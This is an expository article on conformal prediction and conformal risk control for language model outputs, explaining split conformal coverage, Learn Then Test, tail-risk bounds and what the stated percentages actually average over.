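# What conformal guarantees on language model outputs certify

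## Background: calibration data, exchangeability and the coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that treat a predictive model as a black box and use a batch of examples with known answers to choose a cut-off for what the model may output. A theorem then bounds how often the resulting output will be wrong on new cases. Statisticians developed the approach from the late 1990s for classification and regression, and since 2023 researchers have adapted it to the free text that language models write.

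Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe alongside a blood-pressure drug. The model writes six sentences, a conformal filter deletes two, and the other four appear under the label "90% guaranteed". In the theorem behind the label, the 90% is usually an average over many questions and over many batches of examples that the developer might have collected. It can differ greatly from the chance that these four sentences are true, which is how the patient will probably read it.

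### Sampled answers and stated confidence

A language model writes by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one. Its responses are therefore typically samples from a distribution, as Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) note in *Conformal Language Modeling*, and the same prompt can yield a right answer once and a wrong one later. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts on two models from 2024 and found that at temperature 0.7 almost every run gave a new text. Even at temperature zero, which should remove deliberate randomness, gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and llama3.1-8b in about 9%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this remaining variation, which comes from the implementation,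 from randomness that is there by design.

A newly generated text may still receive the same verdict. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature, three times on the same 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements. Averages over many prompts can be stable even when individual answers vary, which is one reason theorems about averages are easier to prove.

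A language model's stated confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its mean stated probability of success was 0.617, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). The gap is smaller on more ordinary question answering. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's model stated about 98% confidence in its most confident answers and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated, or mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.

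*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and computed the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time gives an expected score of 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, and five models did worse than guessing. A stated 95% may therefore be very informative or nearly worthless, and a user can't tell which without checking such statements against known answers.

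Conformal methods make that comparison. They also keep the ordering of the model's confidence scores, which is often sound even when the scores themselves are far off. In the conjecture experiment by Khaitan and colleagues, the model resolved 4 of the 17 problems that it had rated at 0.75 or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most widely used version of conformal prediction is split conformal prediction. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces it to a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues. The method is easiest to follow when the possible answers form a short list, as in a multiple-choice exam. It returns a set of answers rather than a single one, and makes the set large enough to contain the right answer with probability at least 1−α, where α is the error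 rate the user tolerates. Statisticians call the probability that the set contains the right answer the coverage.

Two ingredients go in. The calibration set consists of n labelled examples, separate from the training data, each with a prompt X and its right answer Y. The label is the verdict on what is correct; here a person supplies it by writing the answer key. The scorer is a function that rates how likely a candidate answer is to be correct, without seeing the label. The model's own stated confidence can serve. The procedure is then short:

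1. Fix the scorer, and turn its rating into a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y looks wrong for prompt x, for instance one minus the stated confidence.
2. For each calibration example, compute the score of the right answer, Sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ).
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up. Call this threshold q.
4. For a new prompt, return every candidate answer whose score is at most q.

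With n = 100 and α = 0.1, (1−α)(n+1) is 0.9 × 101 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score. Assuming no ties, nine of the hundred right answers score above it, so the miss rate on the calibration set is 9%, slightly below the 10% allowed. This threshold gives a coverage of 91/101, or 90.1%, while the 90th score would give 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the 90% target. With fewer than nine calibration examples at this α, the required rank exceeds n, so the threshold is infinite and the method returns the whole list.

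The proof is an argument about ranks. The right answer to the new prompt also has a score, S₍ₙ₊₁₎, although nobody knows it yet, and the returned set contains the right answer exactly when S₍ₙ₊₁₎ ≤ q. Suppose that no two scores tie. The new score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, in other words when its rank among all n+1 scores, counted from the smallest, is at most k. If pure chance decides the order of the n+1 examples, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the n+1 ranks. Hence

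P(the set contains the right answer) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

When no scores are tied, rounding up raises the coverage above the target by less than 1/(n+1). Ties can only raise it further. They occur in practice, since a model's stated confidences may cluster on a few values, and the sets can then be larger than necessary.

The one substantive assumption, that pure chance decides the order of the examples, is called exchangeability. Examples are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution qualify. So do draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. For example, if a developer shuffles 101 labelled exam questions and calibrates on the first 100, the last one is a valid new prompt. For a language model, the random draw of an answer or a rating can count as part of the example, as long as the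 developer uses the same settings before and after calibration. The coverage probability then averages over that randomness too. Exchangeability fails if staff pick unusually easy prompts for calibration, or if users start to ask different things after launch.

The coverage guarantee also fails if the calibration examples were in the training data. A model tends to fit the data it was trained on, so the correct answers in the calibration set would get scores that are too low. The threshold would then be too low as well, and correct answers to new prompts would exceed it too often. The same problem arises less visibly when a developer tries two models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues include this case as an exercise, in which each model has the guarantee on its own but the chosen one does not.

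For split conformal prediction, the theorem bounds the probability that the returned set misses the right answer. This probability averages over draws of both the calibration set and the new prompt, with the model, the scorer, α and n held fixed. Whoever wrote the answer key decides which answers count as right.

### A bad scorer gives valid but useless sets

The rank argument does not require the model to be accurate or the scorer to rate answers sensibly. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) ask how a set can be statistically valid if the notion of uncertainty behind it is arbitrarily bad. They answer that a bad notion of uncertainty makes the sets larger but leaves them valid.

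Calibration secures the coverage guarantee even with a poor scorer, but how useful the prediction sets are depends on the scorer. Suppose an exam has four options per question and the scorer assigns each option a random number. With n = 100 and α = 0.1, each option, right or wrong, has a 91/101 chance of scoring under the threshold and entering the set. The set therefore contains the right answer about 90% of the time, but it also contains 3.6 of the four options on average. A scorer that always puts the right answer clearly ahead of the rest can reach the same coverage with sets of at most one option.

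An overconfident model is still usable because the threshold is set from its calibration scores. If the model assigns 98% confidence where 82% would be accurate, the scores reflect the exaggeration and the threshold shifts to compensate. A model whose confidence is unrelated to correctness is a harder case, because no threshold on that confidence can separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

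Step 4 requires trying every candidate answer to build the output set, but free text has far too many candidates to try. Quach and colleagues name this as a main obstacle to using standard conformal prediction on language models.

### What the 90% averages over

The rank argument averages over everything at once. Two narrower readings of "90%" are at least as natural, and Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, set out the formulas side by side. In the notation used here, with D for the calibration set and C(X) for the set of answers returned for prompt X:

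| Reading | Statement | What the coverage averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1−α | Calibration sets and new prompts together |
| Calibration-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X), given D) ≥ 1−α, for at least a share 1−δ of possible D | New prompts only, with one calibration set fixed |
| Prompt-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X), given X = x) ≥ 1−α, for every x | Calibration sets, and whatever is random in the answer to x |

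Split conformal prediction at level α guarantees only marginal coverage, which is averaged over random draws of the calibration set and the test point. A company typically calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for all users for months. The coverage those users get is therefore conditional on that one calibration set, and it depends on which examples happened to be sampled.

An exact formula describes how coverage varies from one calibration set to another. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, analysed this variation for split conformal prediction and connected it to results on tolerance regions that John Tukey published in 1947. Assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that scores do not tie. Let F(t) be the probability that the right answer to a new prompt scores at most t. Once the calibration set is fixed,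 the coverage is F(q). Applying F to each calibration score turns the scores into n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so F(q) has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n such numbers. It therefore follows a Beta distribution, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters k and n+1−k. Its mean is k/(n+1), which is the marginal coverage, and its spread shrinks roughly as 1/√n. For α = 0.1, the distribution is as follows.

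| | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 91st smallest score | 901st smallest score |
| Law of the coverage | Beta(91, 10) | Beta(901, 100) |
| Mean | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 points | 0.95 points |
| Calibration sets with coverage below 90% | 45% | 48% |
| Calibration sets with coverage below 85% | 5.5% | under 0.001% |

Nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage below 90%, whether they contain 100 examples or 1,000. More data makes the shortfalls smaller. With 100 examples, coverage falls more than five points short for about one calibration set in eighteen. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes, since coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%. Collecting that many is cheap for an exam with an answer key, but may not be for medical text that experts have to judge.

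A developer who wants the calibration-conditional statement can get it by using a higher threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger. With n = 100, taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 91st gives at least 90% coverage for about 94% of calibration sets, which satisfies δ = 0.1. Vovk also gives a bound that is easier to compute. With probability at least 1−δ, coverage falls short of 1−α by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/2n). For n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this bound guarantees only 79% coverage, while the Beta law gives about 86%.

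The Beta law needs independent draws, not just exchangeability. In the shuffled pool of 101 exam questions, for example, knowing which hundred were used for calibration leaves only one possible test question, and its prediction set either contains the right answer or misses it. If the scores are all different, coverage given the calibration set is 100% in 91 of the 101 equally likely cases and zero in the other ten. The marginal guarantee holds, with coverage of exactly 91/101, but no individual calibration set gives coverage near 90%.

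Vovk also tried split conformal prediction on a collection of emails, with 999 calibration messages, 1,000 test messages and α = 0.05. The error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% over eight random splits, though part of this variation is noise from the finite test set. On average, the prediction sets did not contain the true label for 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam.

The theorem allows such a gap because a marginal guarantee permits errors to be concentrated in one group. In an extreme example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, so a method that always covers A and never covers B has 90% coverage. If group A is questions about common painkillers and group B is questions about drug interactions, the patient who asks about ibuprofen interactions gets an answer labelled "90%" from a method that fails on every interaction question. A prompt-conditional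 guarantee would rule this out, but Vovk proved that, without further assumptions, no method can provide one exactly for prompts that are each individually improbable unless its sets are too large to be useful.

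## From coverage to other losses: risk control, 2021 to 2022

Coverage accounts for only one kind of error, a set that misses the right answer, and treats every miss as equally bad. That works for a multiple-choice exam but poorly for the reply about ibuprofen, which can be right in five sentences and wrong in the sixth, and where an error about a dangerous interaction matters more than one about tablet size. When the notion of error is complicated or some mistakes are worse than others, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a more general framework called risk control.

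The developer chooses a loss, a number for how bad one output is, and the theorem bounds the risk, which is the average loss. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with a stylised example from radiology. A model takes a brain scan and returns a set of possible diagnoses. If the patient has had a stroke and the set leaves it out, the loss is 100. If the scan is normal and the set leaves out "normal", the loss is 0.1. Coverage would count both omissions equally, but a bound on the average loss pushes the method to keep "stroke" in the set even when the model gives it a low probability.

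For text, the loss might be the share of false claims in a reply, the share of important facts that a summary omits, or a toxicity score. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the risk is the miss rate, so coverage is a special case.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends split conformal prediction to such losses with a small change to the calibration rule. The developer needs a setting λ whose higher values make the output more cautious. In split conformal prediction, λ is the threshold, since a higher threshold gives larger sets. In a procedure that deletes doubtful claims, λ could be the minimum score for keeping a claim.

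Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on calibration example i at setting λ, and R̂(λ) for the average of these n losses. The loss must never rise as λ rises (monotonicity), must never exceed some number B, and must be at most α at the most cautious setting. The rule is to take the smallest λ, that is, the least strict setting, for which

(n × R̂(λ) + B)/(n+1) ≤ α.

If no setting passes, the method uses the most cautious one. The chosen setting is called λ̂. By adding B, the method treats the new example as if it had the worst possible loss.

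The proof compares λ̂ with a setting that nobody can compute in practice. Let λ′ be the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n+1 examples, including the new one, is at most α. (The theorem also assumes right-continuity, a technical condition which ensures that this smallest value exists.)

1. The new example's loss is at most B. Any λ that passes the test above therefore also keeps the average over all n+1 examples at or below α, so λ̂ is at least as large as λ′.
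2. By monotonicity, the more cautious setting cannot have the larger loss, so the new example's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ′.
3. The value of λ′ depends on the n+1 examples only as an unordered collection. By exchangeability, the new example is equally likely to be any member of that collection. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore the average over the collection, which is at most α.

Together these steps give E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α. For a 0/1 loss, the rule picks the same threshold as split conformal prediction. The bound is fairly tight. If the examples are independent and the losses are non-negative and have zero probability of jumping at any given λ, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1), which is within two percentage points of α when n = 100 and B = 1.

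A larger B requires more calibration data. In the radiology example B is 100, so with 100 calibration scans the term B/(n+1) alone is about 0.99. A developer who wanted an average loss of at most 0.5 would get the most cautious setting however well the model had done on those scans. With 1,000 scans the term falls to about 0.1.

The theorem bounds the expected loss on a new prompt. The expectation is over draws of both the calibration set and the new prompt, with the model, scorer, loss, α and n held fixed, so the guarantee is marginal. Whoever supplies the labels judges correctness, and the loss turns that judgement into a number.

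Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the rule on a question-answering system from 2020 that extracts short answers from Wikipedia. Their loss was one minus the best word-overlap score between any answer in the returned set and any reference answer, and the target was 0.3. They calibrated on 2,500 questions and tested on 1,110. Over 1,000 random splits, the average loss was 0.2996, with a standard deviation of 0.015. With a mean so close to the target and that much spread, many individual splits must have gone over 0.3, which a marginal guarantee allows. Because the loss measured word overlap with the reference answers, a correct answer in unexpected wording could still count as partly wrong.

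### When a stricter setting raises the loss

Monotonicity fails for one of the most natural losses on text, the share of false claims among those that a filter keeps. If a reply has four claims and one is false, the share is 25%, but it rises to 50% if a stricter setting removes two of the true claims. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) point out this problem in *IntroConformal*, a study of models that describe images, but keep the loss because they want to control the proportion of false claims.

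Without monotonicity, step 2 of the proof fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss under the same rule can then come arbitrarily close to B. For example, suppose there are an enormous number of settings, and at each one the loss is 1 on 99% of prompts, independently of the other settings. By luck, a few settings will have hardly any errors on the calibration set. The rule selects one of these, which then fails on 99% of new prompts.

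They also show how to make the loss monotone, by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any stricter one. The theorem then applies, but the new loss can be much higher than the original. Suppose a reply has ten claims and the highest-scoring one is false. The strictest filter that keeps anything keeps only that claim, so the share of false claims is 100%. The new loss is therefore 100% at every looser setting too, even if the other nine claims are true.

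Researchers have recently found ways around the problem that sacrifice less. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves finite-sample guarantees for non-monotone losses when λ comes from a finite grid and the calibration set is large relative to that grid. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two claims, that monotonicity makes the chosen setting stable when one example changes and that this stability is enough to control the risk. A developer can then try to establish stability another way. For monotone losses, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves any valid rule for choosing the setting, still assuming only exchangeable data.

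### Learn Then Test

A more general solution had existed since 2021. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each setting as a hypothesis to test, which removes the need for monotonicity altogether. The calibration examples must now be independent draws from one distribution. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the candidate settings λ₁, …, λ_N before looking at the calibration data. For each one, state the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds α.
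2. Compute a valid p-value for each hypothesis, meaning a number that falls at or below any level u with probability at most u if the hypothesis is true. For a 0/1 loss with k errors among n examples, it is the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success rate α is at most k.
3. Reject hypotheses by a method that keeps the chance of even one false rejection at or below δ. The settings whose hypotheses fall are the certified ones.
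4. Deploy any certified setting.

With probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets, every certified setting has a risk of at most α. Because this guarantee holds for all of them at once, the developer can use the same calibration data to pick the certified setting that performs best. Split conformal prediction does not allow developers to choose between models this way. If the method certifies no setting, the developer has to improve the model or accept a higher α.

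Step 3 matters because a developer who tests many bad settings will eventually find one that looks good. The simplest correction, due to Bonferroni, tests each of N settings at level δ/N. With n = 100, α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a 0/1 loss, a single setting passes with up to four calibration errors. With ten settings, each can have at most two errors, and with a hundred, at most one.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. The developer orders the settings in advance, usually from most to least cautious, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Because each test uses the full δ, four errors remain acceptable at every step. The drawback is that if a setting fails by bad luck, no later setting can be certified.

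The choice of correction can greatly affect the final guarantee. Atabuzzaman and colleagues used 400 calibration images and up to 20,000 candidate thresholds, with α and δ both at 0.1. After a Bonferroni correction, they could guarantee a limit of 17% false claims for all thresholds together, instead of 10%.

Learn Then Test also handles several settings and several losses at once. For each combination of settings, the developer computes one p-value per loss and keeps the largest, so a combination passes only if it controls every loss. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, applies conformal risk control to hallucinations, which depend on a single threshold. For omissions, which require searching a two-dimensional grid, it uses Learn Then Test with fixed-sequence testing.

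For monotone losses, Bates and colleagues had reached the same type of guarantee without hypothesis tests. Their risk-controlling prediction sets use an upper confidence bound, a number that exceeds the true risk at a given setting with probability at least 1−δ. The developer picks the least cautious setting at which this bound is below α and remains below α at every more cautious setting. This procedure needs no correction for multiple tests because, when the risk is monotone, it can go wrong only if the bound fails at the setting where the true risk crosses α.

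### What the stricter count buys

With 100 calibration examples, α = 0.1 and a 0/1 loss, conformal risk control allows up to nine errors, as split conformal prediction does. A single binomial test at δ = 0.05 allows up to four. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of four or fewer errors would be 2.4%, while the chance of five or fewer would be 5.8%, just above the 5% limit.

| | Conformal risk control | Learn Then Test |
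|---|---|---|
| What it bounds | Expected loss on a new prompt | Risk at the deployed setting |
| What it averages over | Calibration sets and new prompts together | New prompts only, for at least a share 1−δ of calibration sets |
| Who judges correctness | Whoever supplies the labels | Whoever supplies the labels |
| What stays fixed | Model, scorer, loss, α, n | The same, plus δ and the list of settings |
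| Assumption about the examples | Exchangeable | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Assumption about the loss | Bounded and monotone | Bounded |
| Errors accepted, n = 100, α = 0.1 | 9 | 4, at δ = 0.05 |

The stricter count protects against an unlucky calibration set. By the Beta law, the share of calibration sets that lead to a true error rate above 10% falls from 45% when nine errors are allowed to 2.4% when four are allowed. A hospital that calibrates once and then serves patients for a year has good reason to want this protection.

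To lower the average error rate from 9.9% to 5.0%, about half of what the hospital was willing to tolerate, the method has to return larger sets or delete more text. More data narrows the gap between the two counts, which are 99 and 84 with 1,000 examples.

For losses between 0 and 1, the exact binomial test does not apply, and the result depends on which inequality replaces it. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the average calibration loss. At n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this adds 12 percentage points, so Hoeffding's inequality could not certify a risk of 10% even if the calibration loss were zero. The sharper Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality, which Angelopoulos and colleagues use, certifies 10% when the average calibration loss is at most about 3.5%, while conformal risk control allows an average loss of up to 9.1%.

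### One name for two guarantees

Later papers use the name "conformal risk control" for both kinds of guarantee. In the 2022 paper, it refers to the bound on expected loss, which has no δ. Atabuzzaman and colleagues also use the name for their method, but that method follows Learn Then Test, and its guarantee holds with probability 1−δ.

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) bounds the risk among answers that the system actually gives. Kotte tested the method on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 combinations, an inequality that accounts for the variance of the losses certified 72, and a method based on sequential betting certified 80. All three give the same guarantee, so a failure to certify can reflect a loose inequality as much as a bad model.

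A reader can usually tell the two guarantees apart by checking whether the theorem includes a δ. A claim of "at most 10% risk" without a δ is probably marginal.

### What an average loss leaves open

Both guarantees, as described so far, bound an average loss, and very different systems can have the same average. Suppose each answer contains 20 statements and 5% of all statements are false. Every answer might contain exactly one false statement, or 19 answers in 20 might be entirely true and the other entirely false.

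| | Every answer is 5% false | One answer in twenty is wholly false |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of false statements | 5% | 5% |
| Answers with at least one false statement | 100% | 5% |
| Share of false statements at the 90th percentile of answers | 5% | 0% |
| Average share of false statements in the worst tenth of answers | 5% | 50% |

Which system is better depends on the use. A historian who checks every statement anyway may prefer the first, because no answer is worthless, while a patient who acts on a single answer may prefer the second, which is entirely right 95% of the time. A certificate that bounds the average share of false statements at 5% cannot distinguish them. A loss of 1 for any answer that contains a false statement, and 0 otherwise, does distinguish them, but it gives an answer with one false statement in twenty the same loss as a complete fabrication.

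A bound on the average limits how often bad cases can occur. If the average share of false statements is at most 5%, then at most one answer in ten can be half false or worse, because any more would push the average above 5%. This limit is usually too weak for rare but very harmful outputs.

### Bounding the worst answers

Several methods therefore bound the tail of the loss distribution directly, mostly using two measures from finance. Value at risk at level β is the β-quantile of the loss, so at β = 0.9 it is the loss that 90% of answers do not exceed. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss beyond that quantile, here the average over the worst tenth of answers. The second system in the table has a value at risk of zero at β = 0.9 but a CVaR of 50%, so the choice of measure matters.

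Bounding a quantile requires no new theory. Angelopoulos and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that the developer can define a 0/1 loss that equals 1 when the original loss exceeds a limit, and keep its average at or below 1−β. CVaR is harder to bound because it depends on how large the extreme losses are. In *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), Snell, Zollo and colleagues use the sorted calibration losses to bound many quantiles at once, then combine these into bounds on other measures such as CVaR.

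In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) applied these bounds to choosing a system prompt, the instruction a developer puts before every user's query. They wrote 20 candidates for Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, and generated replies to 3,500 queries from an Anthropic dataset. The Detoxify classifier scored each reply's toxicity, and another model scored its helpfulness. They required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies would have a toxicity score of at most 0.05.

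The system prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded this limit on held-out queries, while the most helpful prompt that passed the test stayed within it. With the first prompt, the reply at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity recommended a bomb to a user who had asked how to sabotage a roller coaster. With the second, the model refused that request, and the reply at the same percentile was a harmless remark about country music.

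The guarantee bounds the 92.5th percentile of toxicity, as scored by Detoxify, over new queries and random replies. It holds with 95% probability over draws of the calibration set, for a fixed model, temperature and list of candidates. It does not limit how toxic the worst 7.5% of replies can be. Zollo and colleagues warn that such bounds do not protect each individual user.

They also applied the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to summaries of patients' medical questions. With 500 calibration examples and a limit of 0.33, they could select a system prompt that spread the errors more evenly, but the average quality of the summaries fell.

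Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, bound CVaR by filtering replies. For each prompt, the model generates many candidates, and a scorer that takes little compute discards those that look too toxic. The loss is the human toxicity rating of the worst remaining reply. A looser filter can only add replies, so this loss is monotone even if the scores often differ from human ratings. Bounding this loss also covers whichever remaining reply the system picks. In deployment, the system can keep sampling until a reply passes the filter.

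The theorem bounds the CVaR of this loss over new prompts, with confidence 1−δ over calibration sets, for a fixed model, scorer and sampling procedure. Human raters are supposed to define toxicity, but in the experiment the original Detoxify model replaced them, and versions of it retrained on biased data served as the scorer. The experiment therefore shows how the method performs when the scorer's ratings differ from the reference ratings, but not whether people would find the remaining replies acceptable.

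Chen and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts from a dataset designed to provoke toxic text and sampled 40 replies to each from LLaMA 2 7B, a model from 2023. They calibrated on 60% of the prompts at 95% confidence, with targets between 0.15 and 0.35 for the CVaR over the worst half, quarter and tenth of outcomes. All three versions of their method kept the CVaR on the held-out prompts below its target. The version that estimates CVaR directly from the sorted losses came closest to the target and needed the fewest samples per accepted reply. The number of samples also fell as the rank correlation between the scorer and the judge rose from 0.57 to 0.78.

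The most efficient version has the weakest guarantee because it relies on a normal approximation. Its guarantee holds only as the number of calibration prompts goes to infinity, while the two more cautious versions are valid for any fixed number. The approximation is probably good with 6,000 calibration prompts, where the worst tenth contains 600, but with 100 prompts the worst tenth contains only ten, and a developer would do better to use the more cautious bounds.

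Later work has addressed the looseness of the bounds and the need for a δ. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) notes that the approach of Snell and colleagues tends to overestimate the risk, which makes the resulting outputs less informative than necessary. The 2022 paper on conformal risk control had left open whether a developer could control CVaR without a δ. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) provides a way to do this for monotone and exchangeable losses. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026), by Chen, Shen and colleagues, drops the assumption of a stable distribution and updates the setting as outcomes arrive. Its bound applies to the CVaR of the whole sequence of past losses and reaches the target only in the long run.

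## Sets that contain an acceptable answer: conformal language modeling, 2023

Split conformal prediction cannot try every possible answer when the answers are free text. One way around this is to apply the method to one token at a time, so that the candidates are just the model's vocabulary. Another is to sample answers from the model, and calibrate how many to draw and which to keep.

### Covering the next word

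Many systems generate text with nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p, often 0.9. In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) tested whether such a set has 90% coverage as a prediction set, meaning that it contains the actual next word 90% of the time. They ran OPT models from 2022, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and checked the set at each position. To reach a given coverage, every model needed a higher p than its own probabilities implied, and the larger models were slightly worse. The models were most overconfident where they gave nearly all the probability to a few words. Calibrating p separately for more and less certain predictions corrected the coverage, but the generated text scored about the same on two automatic measures of quality.

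The calibrated version bounds the chance that the next word of a Wikipedia sentence falls outside the set. This probability is an average over the calibration positions and the new position in the text, with the model, α and n fixed. The correct word is the one the sentence's author wrote. Neighbouring words depend on each other, so the positions are not exchangeable. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore repeated the calibration with one random position per sentence and got similar results.

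A guarantee for each token does not extend to a whole answer. If each of 50 tokens had an independent 90% chance of being covered, all 50 would be covered only about 0.5% of the time. The calibration also uses text that people wrote, whereas a deployed model continues its own earlier words, including its mistakes. Finally, the model still has to draw one token from the set. After "Taking ibuprofen with this drug is", the set may contain both "safe" and "dangerous", so the patient may read the wrong word even though the set covers the right one.

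### Drawing answers until the set is good enough

Quach and colleagues work with whole answers. Suppose a model had the same known chance p of giving an acceptable answer on every draw. After k independent draws, the chance of having no acceptable answer would be (1−p)ᵏ. With p = 0.4, five draws would bring it down to 7.8%, which satisfies α = 0.1. Real prompts differ in difficulty and nobody knows p in advance, so the algorithm uses the answers themselves to decide when to stop:

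1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below a threshold λ₂.
3. Discard it if its similarity to any answer already in the set is above a threshold λ₁.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if the confidence score of the whole set has reached a threshold λ₃.
5. If not, draw again, up to a budget of K draws in total.

In their experiments, the quality score is the probability the model gave the answer, adjusted for length. Similarity is ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. They tried three confidence scores for the set, which were the highest quality score in the set, the sum of the quality scores, and the number of draws.

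A higher λ₂ removes more poor answers, but it can also remove a correct answer that the model gave a low probability. A lower λ₁ removes more near-duplicates, but it can also remove a correct answer. For example, two radiology reports that differ only in "left" and "right" are near-duplicates, and at most one of them is correct. A higher λ₃ leads to more draws and larger sets.

To calibrate the thresholds, the developer draws answers to each calibration prompt and labels each answer acceptable or not, using a rule called the admission function. The loss is 1 if the set contains no acceptable answer and 0 otherwise. The developer then uses Learn Then Test to certify combinations of the three thresholds, using part of the labelled data to find and order promising combinations and the rest to test them in that order. Among the certified combinations, the developer picks the one that best balances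 small sets against few wasted draws, meaning draws made after the first acceptable answer. If no combination passes, the method returns nothing.

The resulting guarantee is calibration-conditional. With D for the calibration set,

P( P(the set for a new prompt contains an acceptable answer, given D) ≥ 1−α ) ≥ 1−δ.

"Conformal Language Modeling" bounds the probability that a set contains no acceptable answer, where an admission function determines which answers are acceptable. The model, its sampling settings, the scoring functions, K, n, α and δ stay fixed. The theorem requires independent prompts from one distribution, so it doesn't cover conversations in which each prompt depends on the one before.

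### Four sources of randomness

In the chest X-ray task that Quach and colleagues use as their main example, the inner and outer probabilities average over the following:

| What varies | In the X-ray task | Which probability averages over it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | The X-rays used for calibration, their reference reports and the reports sampled for them | Outer |
| New prompt | The next patient's X-ray | Inner |
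| Sampled answers | The reports the model happens to draw for that X-ray | Inner |
| Reference | The report that a radiologist happened to write for it | Inner |

The admission function compares each sampled report with the reference, so whether a set passes can depend on which radiologist wrote the reference. One might mention a faint scar that another would leave out. The 1−α guarantee also averages over such differences.

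The inner probability combines differences between prompts with differences between runs on the same prompt. Let r(x) be the chance that one run of the procedure on prompt x gives a set without an acceptable answer. The theorem bounds only the average of r over prompts. An average of 10% could mean that one prompt in ten always fails, or that every prompt fails one run in ten. The difference appears when someone asks again:

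| | One prompt in ten always fails | Every prompt fails one run in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate over all prompts and runs | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a second run fails if the first did | 100% | 10% |
| Chance that both runs fail | 10% | 1% |

If r(X) is the chance that a run fails on prompt X, the chance that two independent runs both fail is the average of r(X)², which the theorem does not control separately. In the second system, a patient who runs the procedure twice and reads both sets will see an acceptable answer 99% of the time. In the first, a second run does not help patients whose first set had no acceptable answer, and if both runs give them the same wrong answer, the agreement may reassure them. A developer can find out which system theirs more closely resembles by running the procedure several times on each labelled prompt.

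Real failures seem to depend heavily on the prompt. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) put 2,104 short-answer questions to open models and drew 50 answers to each. On 81% of the questions, pairs of models either both produced the reference answer at least once or both never did. If their failures had been unrelated, they would have matched on 50% to 53%. Chance probably matters more for a system that draws only five answers, because it has little effect over 50 draws.

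### The three experiments

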